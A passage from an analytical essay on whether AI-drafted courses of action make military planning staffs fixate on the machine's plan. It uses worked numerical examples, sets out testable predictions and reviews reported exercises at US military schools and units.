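A staff can become fixated and still end up with a better plan than it would have found alone. Some illustrative numbers show why. Suppose the railway bridge plan is worth 85 points out of 100. A staff without a draft finds it with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise settles for a plan worth 60. Its average is:

0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70

Now suppose the draft halves the chance of finding the better plan, and that a staff that misses it uses the draft. If the draft is worth 70, the average rises to 73:

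0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 70 = 73

With a draft worth 60, the average falls to 65. The break-even value is 66.25, where 17 + 0.8 × (value of the draft) equals 70. With the draft, the staff loses some of its best outcomes but also avoids its worst ones, and either effect can be larger.

The table varies both the draft's value and how strongly it fixates the staff. Without a draft, the average is always 70.

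| Value of the draft | Average if the chance of the better plan stays at 0.4 | Average if it falls to 0.2 | Average if it falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 65 | 60 |
| 65 | 73 | 69 | 65 |
| 70 | 76 | 73 | 70 |
| 80 | 82 | 81 | 80 |

If the draft is worth at least 70, the average cannot fall below what the staff would achieve alone, even if the staff stops searching. Halving the chance of finding the better plan lowers the average by five points when the draft is worth 60 but by only one point when it is worth 80, because the better plan is then a smaller improvement. Stronger models should therefore make fixation less harmful. They may also make it more common, since a better draft gives a staff less reason to look further, but in this example that would not cancel the gain.

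A visibly bad draft does little harm. If a staff sees at once that a draft is worth only 40, it will reject it and return to its own search, losing only the reading time. If the same draft looks convincing and the staff adopts it whenever the staff misses the railway bridge, the average drops to 49. The harm from a mediocre draft goes unseen because it comes from the railway bridge plans that the staff no longer finds. A draft worth 62 is slightly better than what the staff would otherwise settle for, so it looks like an improvement every time the staff uses it.

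The same draft can also help one staff and hurt another. A very good staff that finds the railway bridge 70 percent of the time averages 77.5 points without a draft. If a draft worth 70 points halves its chance of finding the bridge, its average falls to about 75, whereas the ordinary staff's average rose by three points with that draft. A draft would have to be worth about 73.5 points for the very good staff to break even. A headquarters that tests a tool on ordinary staffs and then gives it to its best one could make that staff's plans worse.

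How a staff uses the time it saves also matters. Suppose the draft is worth 70 with its fuel fault and 76 without it. If the staff finds and fixes the fault, its average rises from 73 to almost 78. If it instead searches for other plans and brings its chance of finding the railway bridge back up to 0.3, its average rises only to 74.5. These figures depend entirely on the assumed size of the fault, but they show that improving a draft can be a better use of time than looking for another.

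Published results do not show whether real drafts fall above or below break-even. The U.S. Air Force judged the software in DASH-2 to be about as accurate as humans, while Breaking Defense noted that some of the plans would not have worked. In the later Nellis experiment, which Henley describes, the best tools' plans were viable about twice as often as the humans' plans. These comparisons count workable plans, but a workable plan can still be much worse than an alternative. The results do suggest that a judgement about break-even can soon become outdated. In one DASH-2 case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to over 90 percent.

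### How planning differs from the laboratory

Most participants in the experiments worked alone, whereas a staff works as a group. A group is more likely to include someone who remembers the railway bridge or adds up the fuel times, which should weaken fixation. Chapa and Cantu's students often turned to each other instead of the tool, so a draft may also get less attention in a group. But groups can be overconfident about how widely they have searched. Linsey and colleagues cite research in which people who brainstormed together felt more productive but produced fewer ideas each than people working alone. Junior officers may also stop suggesting alternatives once a colonel has praised the draft. A group should therefore copy fewer faults than a person working alone, but it is unclear whether it will consider more kinds of plan.

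Doctrine requires COAs to differ from one another, which should increase variety, at least on paper. Most experiments had no such rule. The rule works best if the commander decides beforehand what counts as a real difference, for example by asking for one COA that does not use a floating bridge. Asking for more COAs might also help. In Howard and colleagues' study, teams that produced more designs had fewer faults per design, though it is unclear whether producing more ideas reduced fixation or fixation reduced the number of ideas.

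A researcher who sets a chess problem knows the best answer, but nobody on a real staff does. Pfaff points out that operators cannot know in advance whether an AI-developed COA will work, and that the result may not show whether it was a good plan. A plan can fail despite being the best available, or succeed despite faulty reasoning. If the brigade crosses at the mill and wins, the staff will record a success for the tool and never learn that fewer people would have died if it had crossed at the railway bridge. The staff then has no reason to search more widely next time, so the lack of a known answer should strengthen fixation as well as hide it.

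A shortage of time should also strengthen fixation, as it did in the jar experiments, but it makes a draft more valuable. Suppose the brigade has three hours instead of 24, and a staff working without a draft has only a 0.1 chance of finding the railway bridge. Its average falls to 62.5. A draft worth 70 would raise the average to almost 71, even if it halved the chance of finding the bridge. Fixation does the most damage when a staff has enough time to find a better plan but stops looking.

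A staff with more time may work on a plan for days, whereas most laboratory tasks last less than an hour. A long project gives people more chances to recover from a bad start, but they don't always take them. Crilly repeats an account in which established steam-turbine practice helped delay a better gas turbine design by almost a decade, though he warns that such stories are anecdotes with little documented evidence. He also questions variety as a measure of good work, because expert designers often develop one or a few concepts in depth instead of exploring widely. A staff that spends two days improving the crossing at the mill may be doing the same, and it is fair to call the staff fixated only if it could have found a better plan.

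The design experiments with peanuts and coffee cups had no opponent, but an enemy may prepare for the plan it expects. This does not make a staff fixate more strongly, but it makes fixation more harmful. If the enemy expects a floating bridge at the mill, and its preparations reduce the draft's value from 70 to 62, the staff's average falls from 73 to 66.6, below the 70 it would achieve without the draft. The danger is greater if many brigades use the same model and the enemy can learn what plans that model tends to produce. However, an enemy can also read doctrine, and staffs without AI often choose obvious crossings, so a fair comparison would reduce the value of their predictable plans as well.

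### Results that would refute the predictions

The predictions are useful only if an exercise could show them wrong. For each one, the table gives a result that would count against it, provided the exercise included enough staffs and assigned them to conditions at random.

| Prediction | Transfer | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The draft's features and fault recur in the staff's alternatives | Good | Staffs with the draft send the fuel trucks last in their own COAs no more often than staffs without it |
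| The number of COAs holds while their variety falls | Good for number, fair for variety | The COAs that reach the commander, including the draft, contain as many kinds of crossing in both groups |
| An adequate draft hinders the search more than a visibly poor one | Fair | Staffs that reject the crossing below the cliff miss the railway bridge as often as staffs that see the crossing at the mill |
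| Staffs gather information that fits the draft while believing they search widely | Fair | Before the commander chooses a COA, both groups devote the same share of their reconnaissance to the mill, or officers with the draft correctly report that they looked at little else |
| Experience reduces the effect without removing it | Fair | The draft makes no difference to experienced staffs, or they find the railway bridge no more often than inexperienced staffs that also have the draft |
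| Repeated success with the tool strengthens the effect | Fair if the drafts resemble each other, otherwise poor | Staffs with ten successful floating bridges behind them find the railway bridge as often as staffs new to the tool |
| Withdrawing the draft does not restore a fresh start | Fair | After discarding the draft, staffs find the railway bridge as quickly as staffs that never saw it |

Small exercises cannot test most of these predictions. If a draft cut the chance of finding the railway bridge from 40 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 80 staffs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual statistical threshold. Few armies could assemble 160 brigade staffs for an experiment. Researchers could instead use teams of three or four officers and shorter problems, or begin by measuring copied features and reconnaissance requests, which provide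 many observations per staff. Linsey and colleagues detected copying with only 21 people in the two groups they compared.

Another group of staffs should receive the same draft from a human colleague. Commanders already give their staffs early ideas, and if the draft narrowed the search equally whether a person or a machine wrote it, that would suggest a problem with early plans in general. If the machine's version had a larger effect, researchers could ask whether its polish, its speed or the staff's trust in it was responsible.

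## What staffs working with language models have been seen to do

Most published accounts of staffs planning with language models come from military schools, and most are by people who ran or took part in the exercises. They show when officers turn to a model and how its mistakes get into a plan, but none is a proper test of the predictions.

### The War College game of 18 July 2025

The case most like the river-crossing example comes from the US Army War College, where officers on a course for theatre army staffs played a game set in the Pacific. Wilcox and Metcalf describe a team that had access to Donovan, a Scale AI planning system that ran GPT-4o on a classified network. They do not give the team's size.

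The organisers had discouraged the team from using the model at the outset because of what they had seen in an earlier game. The team asked the model, Donovan, for solutions as soon as the rules allowed it, which was still in an early phase. Donovan's first recommendation looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the team built on it. Thirty minutes into play, the players realised that those limits made the plan flawed. One of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that relying on the model delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose the game.

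They call this anchoring and automation bias. They use "anchoring" to mean that the team's thinking stayed close to the machine's plan, a meaning nearer to fixation.

The remark is fairly good evidence that one player trusted the machine too much. The player had a sound reason to reject the plan but appealed to the machine's authority instead. Wilcox and Metcalf present the remark as deference, but the player could also have been explaining why nobody had checked the resources earlier.

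The evidence of fixation is much weaker, because the account does not describe any plans the team devised itself, before or after the fault was discovered. If the team's next plan kept most of Donovan's scheme, the players may have been fixated, or they may have sensibly repaired a plan that had one fault. If they quickly switched to a different approach, they were not strongly fixated on the first plan.

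The delay is ambiguous too. Wilcox and Metcalf count the thirty minutes from the start of play, not from when Donovan produced the plan, and a team that had written the same flawed plan itself might have needed just as long. The episode does fit the prediction that a bad draft holds a staff's attention until someone can see what is wrong with it. The game probably shows over-trust in one player, along with a delay that could have come from fixation or ordinary oversight. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence "anecdotal and experiential".

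Donovan's weaknesses may explain the fault in the plan. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) reports on a week-long classified game in May 2025. War College staff found that Donovan gave figures such as movement times without calculating them, and that it could not reason reliably about geography. Newer systems can use ordinary software for such calculations, so this kind of fault should now be rarer. A team that finds fewer faults may also check for them less.

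Wilcox and Metcalf also describe an exercise on 1 July 2025, in which student strategists proposed a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Neither the students nor the model mentioned Taiwan. Similarly, people shown a measuring cup without an overflow device left the device out of their own designs. But the lead facilitator said that student proposals had been omitting Taiwan since it faded from the news, so the students might well have missed it without a model. Their final policy was also far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, which is evidence that they didn't simply copy it.

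### Two Marine Corps schools

In the 2024–25 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a small number of students a language-model tool in four of its five planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu, one an instructor and the other a student at the college, drew on student surveys and the vendor's usage data.

Students used the tool most in mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it in those steps said it gave them better answers. Practice may have improved their prompts, or the students who got poor answers may have stopped using it.

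If staffs mostly use models in mission analysis, any narrowing may begin with the description of the problem. A summary that gives the brigade's task as "build a bridge at the mill" already excludes the railway bridge, even if officers write every COA themselves. Perttula and Liikkanen suspected that examples work in roughly this way. Usage figures cannot show where narrowing begins, because twenty prompts in mission analysis might only be requests to explain abbreviations, while a single prompt in COA development could produce a plan that the whole team reads.

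The students tended to turn to each other instead of the tool. This is weak evidence that groups give a draft less attention, because only a few students had access to the tool and the rest had to ask a colleague.

Chapa and Cantu treat low use of the model as a problem to fix. They recommend requiring teams to bring in the model's output at set points in the process, including COA comparison. They also want planners to compare their own analysis with the model's, which would be a useful safeguard if the planners finished theirs first.

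The Marine Corps' Expeditionary Warfare School, whose students are more junior, went further in 2026 by having students build their own tools. Aich reports in *Leading Adaptation at the Point of Friction* that 23 students volunteered for an elective on building them and 13 finished it. Ten of their tools were good enough for planning exercises, including a six-week amphibious exercise with teams of up to 32.

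One tool cut the time to produce command-and-control diagrams, which show who commands whom, from hours to 20–30 minutes. Teams previously had time to offer the commander only one arrangement, but with the tool they could prepare several and compare them.

This is a real benefit, and it was not expected under the prediction that a draft would leave the number of options unchanged. It does not contradict the prediction about variety, because Aich does not report how much the arrangements differed, and two diagrams might differ only in which headquarters controls one company. It is also unclear whether the ideas came from the students or from the tool. If the students already had several arrangements in mind and lacked only the time to draw them, the tool just did the drawing and they had no machine solution to fixate on.

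Aich, who helped lead the elective, observed that students who understood planning well quickly spotted invented information and weak assumptions, while weaker planners often missed them. Some of the AI's products looked polished and plausible but had subtle, operationally significant flaws. Aich gives no counts. The observation bears on the prediction about experience, but it concerns finding faults in a product and does not show whether the better planners thought of more alternatives.

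### Keeping the model out, or asking it for several answers

A brigade staff in the 101st Airborne Division kept AI out of COA development. Three of its officers describe the experience in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, the staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each. The plans officer worked out the COAs at a map with the commander and the operations officer. In one case, he then talked through the plan for twenty minutes while colleagues added details and a tool transcribed the discussion. Thirty minutes later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a draft order.

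The design experiments support this sequence, since people cannot copy features from a plan they have not seen. But the staff had already seen other machine-written material, because AI tools had extracted tasks from the division's order and drafted parts of the mission analysis. The officers say that a staff working from a structured draft behaves "fundamentally differently" from one facing empty paragraphs. They mean this as praise, but a draft could also steer a staff this way. Officers checked the essential tasks, but they could easily have overlooked a task that the tool failed to list.

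Keeping the model out may also have deprived the staff of an approach that nobody at the map had considered. And since the commander was there from the start, the first idea the staff fixed on may have been the commander's.

The officers also report that elsewhere in the process the AI gave units the wrong designations, inverted phase lines, invented control measures, and miscalculated movement times by 30 to 60 minutes. The section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat the output as validated. This suggests that staffs won't accept whatever a machine gives them, although the officers could list only the errors that someone noticed.

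Planners at US Forces Japan took nearly the opposite approach. Denzel (2026) describes their work from inside the team in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*. The planners mostly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through the Maven Smart System, and also experimented with other models on the Ask Sage platform. They were designing a campaign plan, which required them to define the command's purpose. The command's responsibilities include military readiness, managing the alliance with Japan, carrying out policy, and diplomacy.

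The models produced several coherent framings of the command's purpose. Each put one role ahead of the others, and each failed at a different point. The planners asked why all the framings failed instead of choosing the best one. They recommended that the commander accept three separate roles, each with its own missions and functions.

In this case, the planners rejected the assumption, shared by all the machine's answers, that a single framing could cover the whole command. People who drew aliens after seeing three examples with tails found it much harder to leave out the tail. One likely reason for the difference is that the planners watched each framing fail, which a staff with one adequate draft would not see. Still, this is one planner's account of a success, and the same team might have reached the three-role answer without a model.

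Denzel has also seen the opposite, with some staffs acting as if a coherent AI recommendation were an acceptable substitute for a decision. This fits the prediction that an adequate draft ends the search for alternatives, though the cause could equally be over-trust or a wish to avoid a difficult choice.

It is hard to say which approach a tactical staff should prefer. The brigade had about a day to produce each order, while campaign planning usually allows more time to generate framings and discard them. Faults in a statement of a command's purpose may show up in discussion, whereas a tactical plan can look sound until someone works through the timings. A staff that asked for several machine-written COAs would need a quick way to expose their faults, or it might pick the most polished one.

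### Models that test a plan the staff already has

One way to expose faults quickly is to have a model wargame the COAs. At the Army's Command and General Staff College, the 32 students in the one-day exercise that Hauck described used AI to test COAs they had spent three days developing themselves. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) reports that on the sixth turn the AI identified a critical fuel shortage at a staging base, which the students planning logistics had not noticed. This fault was in a human plan, while those in the earlier examples came from the machine.

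The students with AI also identified 40 percent more risks and branches (plans for contingencies) than groups that wargamed by hand. But they played several times as many turns, which could explain the difference. The article does not describe random assignment of students to groups.

Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes another wargame at the college, in which the AI judged the result of each move. A friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI estimated that the battalion would keep 75 percent of its combat power while the enemy fell to 40 percent. The staff thought this too optimistic. When they asked for the reasoning, they found that the estimate was based on fully effective air and artillery support, while they had assumed, without noticing, that the support would have little effect.

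The staff then reran the turn with weaker air and artillery support, and the battalion's remaining strength fell to as little as 55 percent. The authors conclude that the AI's original logic was sound, but the rerun shows only that the model's estimate depended on that support. It doesn't show that 75 percent was realistic. The exchange did expose a hidden assumption, which is useful even if the staff's estimate was the better one.

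The 101st Airborne staff used AI in a similar way. Its executive officer used a tool to generate awkward questions, such as what would happen to the plan for artillery fire if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early. In all three cases the model's criticism came after people had made the plan, so it could not fixate them while they were developing it. However, finding weaknesses in a plan does not by itself produce an alternative.

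### The missing controlled study

Searches of research papers and the web up to December 2026 found no controlled study comparing officers who saw a machine-drafted course of action with similar officers who did not. Armed forces may have run such a study without publishing it.

The closest study of a military group, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), tests over-trust. In it, 236 West Point cadets decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They usually then received advice that the researchers described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022.

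In the easier trials where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, whether rightly or wrongly, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9 percent. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the trials.

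This result is encouraging about over-trust, but it provides almost no evidence about fixation. The cadets formed their own answer before they saw the AI's, whereas a staff with a machine draft sees the machine's answer first. There were also only two possible answers, so nobody had to think of a new one. Cadets are not experienced planners, either. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more over-trust errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy, so the result may not hold for a tool that is nearly always right.

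Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*, ran a study that involved COAs more directly, but with participants less like officers. Ten employees of a defence company, none with military experience, protected a simulated site from intruders and other threats, with and without an AI assistant. The assistant wrote a full COA, but participants saw only its suggested next steps.

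When there were many threats, participants investigated 67 percent of them with the assistant and 84 percent without it, but resolved about the same share either way. Eye tracking showed that they watched the simulation for roughly a quarter less time when the assistant was available, because they were reading its text. This looks like distraction rather than fixation. Evidence of fixation would have required participants to look mainly at the parts of the site that the assistant's plan mentioned.

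Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes an exercise at the Army's staff college in which a staff of 14 students and a two-student team with AI agents each carried out a mission analysis. The human staff took about five hours and the AI team took two. Assessors scored the AI's briefing against the human staff's, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. It scored 60 percent, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on graphics. On that scale, the AI's briefing could not earn credit for anything the human staff had missed. The exercise also ended before COA development.

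In DASH-2, the U.S. Air Force compared the performance of crews with and without software, including how many options they produced. The experiment would have been far more useful for studying fixation if it had also measured how much those options differed. The later Nellis experiment mainly compared machine plans with human ones, and its human baseline was probably low. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), the operators had an hour to solve deliberately unfamiliar problems under stress, after about 20 pages of preparatory reading.

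Researchers have recognised the gap. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 testing practices but left human supervision for future research, partly because studying it requires experiments with people. COA-GPT was part of a large Army exercise in July 2026, yet the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) still lists how generative AI changes planning staffs' work as a question for later.

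The main cases differ in whether officers saw a machine's answer before forming their own, and only one included any comparison with people working without AI.

| Case | People | Machine's plan or framing came first? | Comparison without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| War College game | Not stated | Yes, though the team may have had early ideas | None reported |
| Marine Command and Staff College | A small number with access | Unclear | None reported |
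| Expeditionary Warfare School | 13 tool builders, teams of up to 32 | Unclear | None reported |
| 101st Airborne brigade staff | Not stated | No, but AI helped with mission analysis | None reported |
| US Forces Japan | Not stated | Probably, with several framings | None reported |
| Army staff college, 32-student wargame | 32 | No | Yes, apparently not randomised |

Without a comparison group, these cases cannot show whether the model made a plan better or worse. The War College team might have overlooked the same resource limits in a plan of its own, and the 101st Airborne staff might have developed the same courses of action after reading a machine draft. The cases also do not show how common such failures and successes are. Wilcox and Metcalf oppose handing staff work to AI agents and describe a failure, while Aich and the brigade's officers helped run the work they describe and mostly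 report successes.

Better records would help even before anyone runs a large experiment. The 101st Airborne staff already had a tool that could transcribe a planning discussion. If several staffs recorded their course-of-action development the same way, some with a machine draft and some without, researchers could see which ideas came up, when, and which ones nobody mentioned.
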